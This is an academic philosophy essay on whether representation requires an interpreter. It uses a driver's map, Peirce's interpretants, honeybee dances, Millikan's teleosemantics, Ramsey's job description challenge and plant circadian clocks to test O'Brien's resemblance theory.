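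A match like this can guide behaviour. If the driver's brain prompts her to look for the turning when the rate reaches 30, she will look in the right place. Her brain can also use the rates in place of the towns. The difference between 40 and 30 corresponds to the 4 kilometres of road from Brook to Carse. A mechanism that subtracts one rate from the other can therefore measure that distance without any knowledge of towns, even if no cell measured it separately.

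O'Brien and Opie use the term *structural resemblance* only for cases in which the matching relations belong to the vehicles themselves, as when one firing rate is higher than another. In *functional* resemblance, the matching relations are causal. Three brain states might have no natural order, but if the first usually produces the second and the second produces the third, that sequence could match the order of the towns.

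Second-order resemblance also comes in degrees. The definition above requires only some of the vehicles and relations to match. If every vehicle has a counterpart and all the relations among the vehicles carry over, the mapping is a *homomorphism*. If the mapping is also one-to-one and every object has a vehicle, it is an *isomorphism*, and the two systems have exactly the same pattern. O'Brien expects that representation usually involves something weaker than isomorphism, which is sensible because a useful map leaves most things out.

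In 2015 O'Brien described resemblance theories as unfashionable. Artiga (2026) lists about ten works that defend versions of the idea that exploiting such correspondences helps to make a mechanism a representation, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini, who by 2018 saw an "emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive explanation is structural. But resemblance can be important without being the basis of every thought. Simms, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, argues that vehicles that don't rely on resemblance are better at representing abstract properties, combining with other vehicles, and keeping track of one thing as it changes, and concludes that the mind probably uses both kinds. The driver's idea of a bargain, for instance, applies to pies and second-hand cars, and it isn't obvious what pattern a brain state would have to share with all of them.

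### Goodman's objection

Goodman's remark about the Duke of Wellington and his portrait was one of his three objections to basing representation on resemblance. Resemblance is reflexive as well as symmetric, since everything resembles itself completely, yet things rarely represent themselves. Goodman also argued that resemblance is not sufficient for representation, as the pits in the pavement illustrate.

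O'Brien accepts that resemblance is not sufficient, and argues that all three objections lose their force once we add interpretation. For a mental vehicle, the combined condition is roughly

x represents y if x resembles y *and* x disposes a subject to behave selectively towards y because of that resemblance.

Matching runs both ways, but a condition that requires both a match and an effect on what the driver does about the thing matched can run one way. Her firing rates and the towns match each other, but the rates change what she does about the towns, while the towns don't lead her to do anything about the rates. For the same reason, a rate of 30 doesn't represent itself. It matches itself perfectly, but it makes her look for a turning and doesn't affect how she treats the cells in her own head.

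The objection is also weaker against second-order resemblance than against ordinary resemblance. An isomorphism can always be reversed, but a homomorphism from vehicles to objects doesn't guarantee one from objects to vehicles, so the weaker matches that O'Brien has in mind need not be symmetric. They are still reflexive, because any system matches itself, and he does need interpretation to answer that part of the objection.

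This makes self-representation rare but possible, which fits Goodman's "rarely". One awkward case is a group of nerve cells that damps its own activity whenever that activity climbs too high. The activity resembles itself and regulates itself, yet it would be odd to say that it represents itself. O'Brien can answer that damping isn't something the driver does, so it isn't behaviour towards an object. This answer is harder to give for someone who also counts consequences for further processing as interpretation. They would need another way to separate processing that concerns an object from processing that merely affects one.

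### Which object does the pattern match?

The firing rates have the same problem as the dots on the map, since they match the towns no better than they match three shelves at heights of 50, 90 and 110 centimetres. The names on the map settle which places the dots are about, but the driver's cells have no names. O'Brien replies that the driver's dispositions settle the *domain*, the range of things that the vehicles (here, the firing rates) are about. The rates affect how she drives but not what she does with shelves. Once we know the domain, he says, resemblance determines what each vehicle represents.

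The second step seems to need something more. Suppose the driver is tired and her cells respond sluggishly, so that the rate rises by only 2 for every kilometre. It is now 10 at Aldham, 26 at Brook and 34 at Carse. The gaps are 16 and 8, so the new rates match the towns as well as the old ones did. But she still starts looking for the turning when the rate reaches 30, which now happens after 10 kilometres, so she drives 2 kilometres too far.

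On the new mapping, a rate of 30 correctly represents her as being at the 10-kilometre point, and she turns too late for some other reason. We have as much reason to accept this description as the one we would like to give, on which the rate wrongly represents her as being at Brook. Both descriptions involve the same domain and an equally good match, so to choose between them we have to know which position a rate of 30 is *supposed* to go with. That might depend on how the driver's brain learned to use the rates, or on the role that a rate of 30 plays in her steering. Either way, something besides the pattern helps to fix the content of the individual vehicle.

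### Koch's commentary and O'Brien's reply

O'Brien introduced dispositions to solve what he calls the *content causation problem*, which arises from three individually plausible claims. The driver's thought makes her turn off because of what it is about. What it is about depends partly on things outside her brain. Her brain moves her muscles only through its own internal properties. If all three are true, it is hard to see how the object of her thought can affect her steering. O'Brien answers that a thought's relation to its object amounts to a disposition to respond to that object, and that the brain's internal properties can provide this disposition.

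Koch points out that the three claims do not strictly contradict one another. We could be describing the same turn of the wheel at two levels, in terms of thoughts and in terms of nerve cells. The claims conflict only if we add that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient *physical* cause. The thought must then either reduce to something physical or have no effect.

Her main objection is that if dispositions already capture how thoughts relate to the world, and dispositions are internal to the brain, then O'Brien has solved the problem without resemblance, and the resemblance theory is "only indirectly relevant". Koch adds that the theory might even make the problem disappear. No single firing rate has its content by itself, but the whole pattern of rates depends only on the internal properties of the vehicles. If the pattern fixes the contents, then the contents taken together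 are internal, so the second claim is false and there is no conflict to resolve.

O'Brien, in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, admits that interpretation threatens to "overwhelm" any relation between vehicle and object. He also sees that if the driver's dispositions fixed the content of her thought, that content would be a product of her dispositions and couldn't help to cause them. Similarly, if we call a bend dangerous only because many cars crash there, we can't explain the crashes by the danger. Daniel Dennett accepts this conclusion and gives up the claim that thoughts cause behaviour because of their content.

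O'Brien replies that interpretation "isn't magic", so something about a mental vehicle must explain how it produces the right dispositions, just as something about a bend in a road, such as its camber, must explain the crashes there. Convention can't explain this for thoughts, and he has argued that causation can't either, so he concludes that resemblance must.

This reply answers the suggestion that a ground has no explanatory role left. Dispositions still need explaining, and Koch allows that a theory of content supplies background for understanding why interpretation works. But the reply doesn't show that the ground must be resemblance. It rules out causation using the thermostat argument, half of which is doubtful. It also doesn't address Koch's suggestion that the contents might be collectively internal, although a resemblance theorist might well welcome that suggestion.

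The reply also leaves some doubt about what the resemblance does. The driver turns the wheel because the rate has reached 30 and because of the way her brain is wired. She would make the same movement if there were no village there and nothing for the rates to match. The match explains why she arrives at a pub and not in a ploughed field. O'Brien comes close to this when he writes that the structural properties which ground the resemblance can be exploited to shape behaviour. These properties belong to the vehicles, while the resemblance is a relation between the vehicles and the towns. Resemblance therefore matters because it helps to explain why behaviour succeeds, but this does not show that content causes the driver's movements.

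Koch's objection also keeps some of its force because of O'Brien's own answer about shelves. He uses the driver's dispositions to settle that the firing rates are about places on a road, so that part of their content can't explain why she has dispositions towards those places. At most, resemblance can explain how she distinguishes one place from another within the domain.

### Why does a capacity seem to be enough inside the mind?

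O'Brien's account seems to set different standards for representation outside and inside the mind. Outside it, representation is a process in which a vehicle triggers a thought, so a map that could trigger one but hasn't has only the capacity to represent. But O'Brien explains a thought's contact with the world as a capacity to regulate behaviour towards particular things. Suppose the driver has a puncture after 3 kilometres and goes home by train. Her belief that Brook was 8 kilometres away never led her to turn off there, but it was still a belief about Brook.

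O'Brien says that a mental vehicle must modify the subject's dispositions, which is an actual change even if she never acts on it. This reading brings the two halves closer together, because both require something to happen, a thought in one and a change of dispositions in the other. But the disposition may last for years, much longer than the thought. If the driver looks at the map for ten seconds, the map represents the towns to her for about ten seconds, while her memory of it continues to represent them when she is asleep.

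O'Brien's reply to Koch blurs the contrast further. He writes there that the *Mona Lisa*'s status as a representing vehicle depends on its "capacity to trigger interpretations". If that capacity is enough for a painting to represent, the two standards are the same. But then it is hard to maintain his claim in the original paper that words and pictures don't represent independently of their effects on us.

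The regress gives O'Brien a good reason to choose a different *kind* of effect for mental vehicles, since the effect can't be a further thought, but no reason to accept a capacity in place of an effect that actually occurs. If he required the driver to turn the wheel, the regress would still stop, because turning a wheel isn't a thought. The objection to this requirement is that people never act on most of their beliefs. But many maps also sit unused in glove compartments most of the time, so anyone persuaded by this objection for beliefs should at least consider it for maps.

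A more promising justification is that a memory is already connected to the mechanisms that steer the driver's behaviour. It needs only a suitable occasion, whereas someone has to find a map, unfold it and know how to read it. Most memories do differ from most maps in this way, but only by degree. The driver may need to see the church before she remembers the turning, while the map open on her passenger's knee needs only a glance. It is hard to see why a difference of degree should decide whether a capacity is enough.

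O'Brien could treat mental and external representation alike by requiring that a mental vehicle be in use whenever it represents something. But then the driver's memory of the map would stop being about Brook each time she fell asleep, which few people would accept. He could instead let a capacity be enough for maps too, but then he would have to give up the claim that representation outside the mind requires that a thought occur.

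## Does a map that nobody reads represent anything?

Take a copy of the driver's map that went straight from the press into a drawer, so that nobody has looked at it, not even the printer. Whether it already represents the three towns depends on what it means to require an interpreter, and the requirement can mean at least four things:

- *Current reader*: someone is interpreting the vehicle now.
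- *Past reader*: someone has interpreted it at least once.
- *Available reader*: someone who exists could interpret it.
- *Possible reader*: there could be someone who interpreted it, whether or not any such person exists.

These requirements can't be fully ranked by strictness. Anything with a current reader meets all four, and anything that meets one of the others also has a possible reader. But a vehicle can have had readers and have none available, because they have all died, or it can have plenty available and never have had one, like the map in the drawer. An *actual representation* is a vehicle that someone is interpreting, or has interpreted, as being about its object. A *potential representation* is one that someone could interpret in this way, but nobody has.

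Three other objects help separate the requirements. A clay tablet carries a script that its scribes could read but nobody alive can. A guidebook to Brook stands on a shelf after a disease has killed everyone on earth. The tide has left forty pebbles on a beach that nobody visits, in a line that happens to match the coast of an island a thousand kilometres away.

| | Current reader | Past reader | Available reader | Possible reader |
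|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened map | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undeciphered tablet | No | Yes | Depends on "could" | Yes |
| Guidebook after the last death | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance pebbles | No | No | Depends on "could" | Yes |

No living scholar can read the tablet, but one might learn to if enough similar tablets turned up. A walker who came across the pebbles would already have the skill to read them, but no reason to try.

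Most people would probably say that the map and the tablet represent something, accept the guidebook with some hesitation, and reject the pebbles. No column gives those answers. Requiring a current reader excludes all four things, and requiring only a possible reader includes them all. Requiring a past reader excludes the map, and requiring an available one excludes the guidebook. The pebbles differ from the other three in their origin. People made the map, the tablet and the guidebook, or built the machine that made them, by following a system that people also used for reading.

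### Opening and closing the map

O'Brien would say that the unopened map doesn't yet represent the towns but only has the capacity to make people think of them. He believes we can revise ordinary talk to fit this without much harm. Ransdell (1966), in *Charles Peirce*, finds a similar distinction in an essay Peirce published in 1867. Anything can be a sign if some character of it fits it for the role. This character gives the thing "sign-potentiality", but the thing is not actually a sign until someone interprets it as one. Given Ransdell's "until", the map could remain a sign after its first reading, but under O'Brien's definition it stops representing the towns when the driver looks away, because the process he calls representation has stopped.

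Suppose she opens the map in Aldham, folds it after half a minute, and opens it again at the church to check the turning. On O'Brien's account, the map stops representing the towns when she folds it and starts again when she reopens it, although the ink and the road haven't changed. The same applies to parts of the map. While she studies the gap between Aldham and Brook and gives no thought to Carse, the third dot represents nothing to her.

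Requiring only a past reader raises the same problem about the map's parts. If a county map shows two thousand villages and its one previous owner only looked up Brook, nobody has interpreted the other dots on that copy. Whether the map represents some remote farm would then depend on whether the owner once happened to look at its mark.

An example of Peirce's takes this to an extreme. If someone lays a map of an island on the ground of that island, Peirce wrote, some point on the map, "marked or not", will ordinarily represent the very spot on which it lies. We can find this point for the map of the three towns, which has a scale of 1 to 100,000. Lay the sheet along the road, facing the right way, with the dot for Aldham at the 8-kilometre mark in Brook. A place *x* kilometres along the road then appears *x* centimetres beyond that mark, so it lies under its own point on the map when

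x = 8 + x/100,000.

This gives an *x* of about 8.00008. The point is less than a thousandth of a millimetre beyond the centre of the dot for Brook, too close for any driver to pick it out. Peirce still says that such a point represents its place, which makes sense because the scale assigns a place to every point on the sheet, including those nobody will ever consider.

O'Brien can make most of these consequences less odd by talking about capacities. We say that the driver took the map out of the drawer because it shows where Brook is. He can say that she took it out because she could learn where Brook is by looking at it, which explains her action equally well. Ordinary speech may also be compatible with his view. "The 43 bus goes to Carse" is true at midnight, when the bus is in the depot, because English uses the present tense for what things regularly do. Perhaps "this map shows three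 towns" is the same kind of statement.

It is harder to say what the capacity is. If a map has it merely because it might make somebody think of the towns, then the smell of its ink has it too, and the pebbles have a similar capacity in relation to the island. Suppose instead that it is the capacity to make people think of the towns *when they read the map as people read maps*. The pebbles are then much easier to exclude, but this capacity covers nearly everything people wanted to say with the word "represents", and the map has it even in the drawer between readings. Whether we reserve the word for the moments of reading is largely a choice about words. O'Brien chooses differently for the driver's memory of the map, which he allows to be about Brook while it merely disposes her to act.

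### The effect a sign has and the effect it would have

Peirce gave different answers at different times. In *On the Nature of Signs* (1873), he wrote that a thing is a sign only to a mind that considers it one, and that what is not a sign to any mind "is not a sign at all". By that test, the unopened map is not a sign. But five years earlier, in a passage that *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* quotes, he had written that the meaning of a thought lies in what later thoughts *may* connect it with, and had called this meaning "altogether something virtual".

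Peirce later distinguished the dynamical interpretant, which is an effect the sign actually has, from the final interpretant, which is an effect it would have. In a 1909 text quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that we can state the final interpretant as a conditional: if such and such happened to any mind, the sign would lead that mind to such and such conduct. A conditional like this can be true of an unread map in a drawer. But the map has no dynamical interpretant, because a dynamical interpretant is an event and that event hasn't happened.

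The dynamical interpretant fits the requirement of a current or past reader, and the final interpretant fits the requirement of an available or possible one. Peirce's commentators disagree about which interpretants a sign must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dynamical interpretant as one that any sign must have, and holds that a sign signifies only by being interpreted. *Peirce's evolving interpretants* (2022) also credits the later Peirce with the view that each sign has three interpretants. If all three must already exist, the unopened map lacks at least one of them.

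In his book *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, T. L. Short (2007) argues that a sign need only be interpretable. His main evidence is a March 1909 letter to Victoria Welby in which Peirce says that each sign must have "its peculiar Interpretability before it gets any Interpreter". Peirce identifies this interpretability with the immediate interpretant, the unanalysed effect that the sign might be expected to produce, and calls it an abstraction that consists in a possibility. Actual interpretations realise this possibility in different ways. In Short's example, the smell of a fox makes a hound run upwind and a rabbit run downwind, while a man who knows the scent thinks "Fox!"

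A 1907 manuscript by Peirce supports Short. In it, Peirce gives examples of signs that have no interpreter. A Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns automatically from punched cards, produces pictures that burn before anyone can see them. An apparatus records the results of experiments with model boats, but nobody studies the record. A bank keeps books from which nobody draws up a balance sheet. When a sign has no interpreter, Peirce writes, its interpretant is "what it would determine in the interpreter if there were one". The map that went straight from the press into the drawer is much like a picture from the loom, so Peirce would have counted it as a sign in 1907. The encyclopedia's wording is closer to his view in 1873.

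But it is less clear whether Peirce would have accepted a merely possible reader as enough. "If there were one" suggests that he would. In all three examples, though, there are plenty of people who could have looked at the picture, the record or the ledger. The examples count against requiring a current or past reader, but they don't show that a sign could do without an available one. A sentence in *Lowell Lecture III* (1903), the draft in which Peirce discusses giving, seems stricter. He writes that speech "has no real meaning unless it will influence conduct". Taken literally, this would make a letter lost in the post meaningless. Shortly before, however, he speaks of what will happen "if the conditions present themselves", and he probably intends the same condition here.

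### The misprint that nobody has seen

The best argument against requiring an actual reading is that a map can be inaccurate before anyone reads it. Suppose the copy in the drawer comes from the batch in which the middle dot is 2 centimetres too far along. Before anyone opens a copy, the printer notices the fault in his computer file and recalls the batch because the maps are wrong about Brook. A sheet of paper can be wrong about Brook only if it represents Brook, so these sheets must have represented it before anyone read them.

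O'Brien could reply that the maps are wrong only in that they would mislead anyone who read them. A driver who opened one would think Brook is 10 kilometres from Aldham, when it is 8.

The misprint is wrong because anyone who read the map by its scale, and trusted it, would get a false belief. Both conditions are needed, since a driver who takes the centimetres to stand for miles will get a false belief from a good map, while someone who has lived in Brook all her life won't get one from the misprint. This reader is hypothetical, but the sheets already have a scale, and so a right way to be read, even if nobody ever opens them.

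Peirce's final interpretant is a good standard for judging how someone reads a correct map, but it can't account for the misprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Savan's view that Peirce intended it as a norm for judging actual interpretations, and by that norm a driver who glances at a correct map and mistakes an 8-centimetre gap for a 3-centimetre one has misread it. But Peirce thought of the final interpretant as the result that sufficient inquiry would reach, and sufficient inquiry into the misprinted map would include driving along the road and discovering that Brook is 8 kilometres away. The final interpretant would then be true, although the map is wrong. To describe the error, we have to compare the road's actual 8 kilometres with the 10 kilometres that the scale assigns to the gap, a figure that belongs with the immediate interpretant.

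Short similarly complains that Peirce had scientific inquiry too much in mind. He thinks one sign can have several final interpretants, depending on what people want from it. In one of Peirce's examples, his wife wakes up and asks what sort of day it is, and he tells her it is stormy. Short says the ideal result for her is the right decision about her umbrella, which requires far less than the whole truth about the weather.

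The argument from accuracy therefore shows that some standard exists before anyone reads the map, but not that the standard could exist if nobody ever read maps. Similarly, if a locksmith cuts a key a millimetre out, the key is wrong before anyone tries it, because there is a lock that he cut it for. It doesn't follow that keys could be right or wrong in a world without locks. The unopened misprint is a good reason to drop the requirement of a current or past reader, but not the requirement of an available reader.

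### If anyone could read anything

If a possible reader is enough, the danger is that everything will represent everything. Call the forty pebbles p₁ to p₄₀ and choose any forty other things, such as the pubs in the county, q₁ to q₄₀. A list that pairs each pebble with a pub is a rule *h* such that

h(pᵢ) = qᵢ for every i from 1 to 40.

Someone who had learned the list could look at any pebble and think of the corresponding pub. By this standard the pebbles already represent the pubs, and any other forty things equally well. Their match with the island's coast makes no difference, because pebbles thrown down anywhere would also meet the standard.

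One remedy is to restrict the rules. The rule for a flat map drawn to scale has only four adjustable numbers: one for the scale, one for the rotation, and two for the position. Each pebble has two coordinates, so matching two pebbles with two points on the coast fixes the rule. The other thirty-eight pebbles have seventy-six coordinates that must then match without further adjustment, and hardly any scattering of pebbles would pass. But the restriction has to be fairly tight. If the rule may also stretch the map in one direction and slant it, there are six adjustable numbers, and any three pebbles not in a straight line will fit any three places not in a straight line.

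The list of pubs can also be excluded because nobody who uses it relies on the pebbles the way the driver relies on the gaps between the dots. Whoever wrote the list already had to know about the pubs, and its answers don't change if a wave moves a pebble. But neither reason excludes the pebbles as a map of the island, since they match its coast by the ordinary rule.

Short tries to avoid the difficulty by requiring that the interpretation be *justifiable*. He defines a thing as a sign of an object if it has an actual relation to that object which could, for some possible purpose, justify someone in interpreting it as a sign of the object. (A relation between things of the two types will also do.) The relation has to hold now. In his example, a bear smells a certain kind of rot in a log and digs for grubs. If that rot used to come from grubs but now has some other cause, the smell is no longer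 a sign of grubs, not even an unreliable one.

This rules out the arbitrary list, but Short concedes that it still counts a great many things as signs. He says that even the most tenuous connection makes one thing a sign of another, because we can always imagine a creature desperate enough to be justified in relying on it. A hungry bear in a bad year may respond to a faint smell that it would ignore in a good one. Short accepts that one object may therefore be an infinite number of different signs.

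That is reasonable for evidence, since a wet pavement is slight evidence of rain, of a burst pipe and of a street cleaner. It is less helpful for distinguishing maps from everything else. The puddles in the yard were supposed to show that a reliable connection is not enough for representation, but on this definition they represent the rain and much else. The pebbles also count as a representation, because they really do resemble the coast, and a sailor who had checked the resemblance could sensibly use them to plan a landing.

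Peirce had a stricter view of likeness in 1873. He said that a portrait is a sign of its sitter because it looks like her and because the painter worked from her, so her appearance helped to cause the picture's. He extended this to predictions. A forecast can't be an effect of the storm it predicts, but both can be effects of the same earlier weather. The pebbles have no such connection to the island, direct or indirect.

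Living people can invent rules too, so the triviality doesn't come only from imaginary readers. Over lunch the driver puts down the pepper pot and says, "That's Brook", and then makes the salt cellar Carse. Before she spoke, she already could have taken the pepper pot to stand for Brook. If that had been enough, every pepper pot in the county would have been a potential representation of Brook, and of everywhere else. "She could interpret it" may mean that she could apply a rule she already follows or that she could adopt a new one, and the triviality comes from counting new rules.

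### Solubility and food

This suggests a middle position, which counts only rules that people already follow. An unread vehicle represents an object *for* a group at a given time if the group has an established way of reading such things, and if any member who found the vehicle and read it that way would be guided by it in thinking about the object. The map in the drawer meets both conditions, and it still represents the towns when it is folded. The pepper pot doesn't represent Brook until lunch. The pebbles don't represent the island until someone adopts them as a chart, because the established way of reading maps applies to things made as maps, and readers rely on that origin when they trust a map.

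Peirce gives this position some support. Writing about the map laid on its own island, he says that unless a sign is its own object, some explanation or context must exist "either in thought or in expression" to show on what system, or for what reason, the sign stands for that object. So a merely possible system doesn't seem to be enough. In an 1865 Harvard lecture, he also described a word's meaning as a power the word acquires, and a word can have an acquired power while nobody is using it.

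A power of this kind is a disposition, like solubility. Salt in a packet is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, hay in a barn is food before any cow eats it. Both comparisons support the claim that the unopened map already represents the towns, but they have different implications for the guidebook. Salt would still be soluble if all the water in the world disappeared, because solubility depends on what salt is like, but it would be odd to go on calling hay food if all the animals that eat it disappeared. If something were food merely because a possible animal could eat it, coal would be food too.

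The words in the guidebook depend on interpreters. Only a rule that people follow connects "church" with churches, and nobody is left to follow it. Short draws the same distinction among grounds of representation. He says that rules of interpretation wouldn't exist without interpreters, while causal laws and resemblances would. Suppose the guidebook has a captioned photograph of the church. After the last person dies, light from the church still explains the patches of grey, and they still look like the church, but the rule behind the caption no longer exists. Neither the picture nor the caption represents the church *for* anyone any more. A visitor from another planet with eyes like ours could understand something of the picture straight away, but would have to work out the rule for the caption.

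In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece and Crete that nobody had been able to read for about three thousand years. Many of the tablets written in it were administrative records, including counts of sheep. According to the middle position, a sheep count represented sheep to the scribes, represented nothing to anybody in 1900, and represents sheep again to those who have learned to read it. These changes are less strange than the ones caused by folding a map, because they depend on what people can do rather than on where somebody is looking.

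They are still rather strange, because Ventris discovered what the tablets recorded rather than deciding it, and he could have been wrong. A defender of the middle position can say that Ventris discovered what the scribes had used their signs for, which is a fact about the past. Similarly, a historian might find out which door an old key used to open, or get it wrong, even though the house burned down long ago and the key now opens nothing.

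Anyone who insists that the tablet still represented sheep in 1900 can count as its readers all those who could read it by the rules its maker followed, whether or not they are still alive. This gives the ordinary answer in all four cases, that the map, the tablet and the guidebook represent something and the pebbles don't. But it works only for things that people made by such rules. Nobody made a molehill on an unvisited lawn, the firing rates in the driver's brain or the numbers stored in a switched-off neural network by rules for reading them. In these cases we have to either find something else that uses the vehicle or hold that a match can represent even if nothing ever exploits it.

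## Can the interpreter be an unthinking mechanism, or be absent?

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the upright comb. She runs in a straight line while waggling her body, circles back, and runs the line again. The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out in the 1940s how the dance corresponds to the food's location. The angle between her run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. She also runs for longer when the food is further away, very roughly a second for each kilometre. So if she runs for two seconds at 40 degrees to the right of straight up, the nectar is about 2 kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Other bees follow her movements, leave the hive, and fly there.

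The followers get from the dance more or less what the driver gets from her map, but few people would say that they have thoughts about nectar. Ruth Millikan's theory, which she set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), doesn't require them to. She calls the dancer the *producer* of the sign and the followers its *consumers*, and a consumer only has to use the sign in doing its own job. (In that book she called the dance an "intentional icon" and kept the word "representation" for signs whose consumers identify what the signs are about. She later called the dance a representation too.)

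### Consumers that don't think

Millikan's theory is a form of *teleosemantics*, which bases content on biological function. Defenders of teleosemantics usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or some similar process selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates her version with monkeys that have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. These responses determine what the calls are about, because a call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive.

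The bees need a longer explanation, because there are as many possible dances as there are places to find nectar. Write (θ, t) for a run of t seconds at θ degrees to the right of vertical, and let a rule *r* pair each dance with a place:

r(θ, t) = the place θ degrees to the right of the sun and about t kilometres away.

Some mechanism in the followers turns the dance (θ, t) into a flight to r(θ, t). Natural selection preserved this mechanism because such flights brought home enough food to be worth making, which they did when there was nectar at r(θ, t). Millikan takes that condition to be the dance's content, so the content of the dance (40, 2) is that there is nectar 2 kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The dance also corresponds to the flight the dancer has just made, but this makes no difference to her followers, who would still find the nectar if she had danced the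 right angle by luck.

This theory can easily describe error. If a farmer mows the clover while the bee is dancing, her followers fly 2 kilometres and find stubble. Her dance was false, because the condition that normally makes such a flight worthwhile didn't hold. Most dances could even be false. If only one flight in three led to nectar, following the dances might still be better than searching at random, so natural selection could favour it.

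Millikan's account also avoids the regress, because the bee that follows the dance responds by flying, and a flight doesn't need interpreting in turn. But the account is still triadic, since it includes a vehicle, an object, and an effect that relates a user to the object. Von Eckardt would only have to decide whether that effect is cognitive.

A drawback is that a great many things become representations. Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that, for Millikan, a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Kim Sterelny worried that saliva would represent food. These examples also make the account of error somewhat less convincing. If a slammed door sets off your adrenaline, the adrenaline is wasted, but it seems odd to call it false.

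It is also hard to say which condition the consumer's history singles out. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, notes that teleosemanticists have proposed three contents for the frog's bug-detecting state: a fly, frog food, and a small dark moving thing. These proposals differ on when the frog is mistaken. If it snaps at a lead pellet, its state is false on the first two proposals and true on the last. If it snaps at a poisonous fly, its state is true unless the content is food. When the frog's ancestors caught something, all three conditions usually held, so counting past successes won't separate them. Millikan can explain how error is possible, but to say which snaps are errors she needs a reason to prefer one description of those successes.

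### Doing the job of a representation

William Ramsey complains that theories like Millikan's concentrate on how a state gets its content and neglect what the state does with that content. A compass needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains what it indicates. But Ramsey (2007) observes in *Demands on a Representational Theory* that someone could understand that dependence perfectly without knowing that people use the needle to find their way. He therefore asks anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain how it functions as one in its system. He calls this the *job description challenge*.

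The challenge is harder than it sounds. If a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump, but explains that the pump works by absorbing a chemical, she has described a sponge rather than a pump. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had a similar problem because he defined designation too broadly. On his definition, X designates Y for a process if the process takes in X and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion takes in cold beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, but the beer doesn't designate that food.

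He thinks Millikan's notion of consumption is clear enough for signals between animals, but obscure inside a head, where there are only cells that affect other cells. He concedes in a footnote that she may be open to a better reading. He accepts that maps, road signs and compasses have thinking users, but his own account of inner states has to do without them to avoid the regress.

Ramsey's solution is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels. This keeps the car on an S-shaped road because the groove has the same shape as the road. In another version, a rod sticks out at the side and turns the wheels the other way when something pushes it in. Ramsey counts the groove as a stand-in for the road, but the rod as a mere *receptor*, a part that reliably reacts to something. The infrared sensor in an automatic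 tap is also a receptor. It turns the water on when hands come near, but it doesn't represent hands any more than an ordinary tap handle does.

A system can even exploit a reliable reaction without using it as a representation. You might plant a tree where its shadow will fall on your chair in the afternoon. The shadow depends on the position of the sun, and you use this dependence to stay cool, not to find out where the sun is. If you told the time by the shadow, you would be using the same dependence to represent something.

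In *Minds, Materialism and Mental Representation*, Hegarty argues that content and use together are not enough for representation. He borrows John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols. The symbols mean something to the people outside, and the man uses them to produce the right answers, but he doesn't use them *because* of what they mean. Hegarty concludes that a representation's content must explain how the system uses it. The groove meets this requirement only in a weak sense. The rudder responds to the groove's shape and would follow it on any road, but the groove's match with this road explains why the car stays on the road.

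It is harder to say when the groove is wrong. If a child puts the car on a road that bends the other way, the car will leave the road, but the groove could be an inaccurate map of this road or an accurate map of another. The car can use the groove without a thinker, but we can call the groove inaccurate only if we know which road it is meant for, and for a toy that depends on what its makers and owners have in mind.

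### Clocks in plants

Plants are a better test because nobody designed them. They bear on Morgan's argument that Ramsey's distinction between stand-ins and receptors collapses. Morgan takes the best statement of the structural view from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who sets three conditions. The vehicles must match their objects in structure, causal relations must establish and maintain the match, and the vehicles must be able to guide behaviour towards those objects.

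Many receptors satisfy all three conditions. For example, fruit flies have nerve cells whose activity varies in proportion to the temperature, so the order of the firing rates matches the order of the temperatures. The flies use these cells to avoid heat. Even the oil light on a dashboard has a structure that matches something, although it has only two states. A fuel gauge makes finer distinctions, but Morgan sees no reason to say that it measures something and the oil light doesn't.

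Nearly all organisms, including plants, have a *circadian clock*, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours. A plant's clock meets Gallistel's conditions for a representation because the cycle matches the earth's rotation, daylight maintains the match, and the plant relies on the cycle to time what it does. The clock of a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years doesn't meet them. Its 47-hour cycle helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish that the fish uses it to deal with.

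A plant's clock can work without sunlight, much as the driver can think about Brook from her armchair. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days in darkness. *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, uses its clock to prepare its chemical defences against insects, also without sunlight. Morgan concludes that things without minds can have structural representations, even ones that work in the absence of their objects. Having such representations therefore doesn't make a system a mind. If memory and planning involve mental representations, something else must make them mental. Ramsey can accept this, and told Morgan that plant clocks might well count as structural representations.

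The clock also raises the question of error more sharply than the toy does. Suppose one plant's clock takes 24 and a half hours per cycle in the dark. After four dark days it is two hours late, so the leaves turn two hours late too. As with the tired driver's firing rates, we could say the clock is wrong about sunrise, or that it is right about a later time and the error is in the leaves' response. Gallistel's three conditions don't clearly decide between these descriptions. Fred Dretske's theory can decide, because it requires that selection or learning gave the state its role, and natural selection favoured clocks that got the leaves into place by sunrise. Morgan regards the two theories as nearly interchangeable. They may well pick out the same representations, but Dretske's better explains why a slow clock is wrong.

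O'Brien defines non-mental representation as a process in which a vehicle triggers thoughts in a subject. The bee's dance, the groove and the plant's clock are not states of a mind, and what uses them needn't think. If any of them represents something, the definition doesn't cover all non-mental representation. O'Brien could deny that they represent, but that would be awkward, because he used a thermostat, which has no thoughts either, to argue for resemblance.

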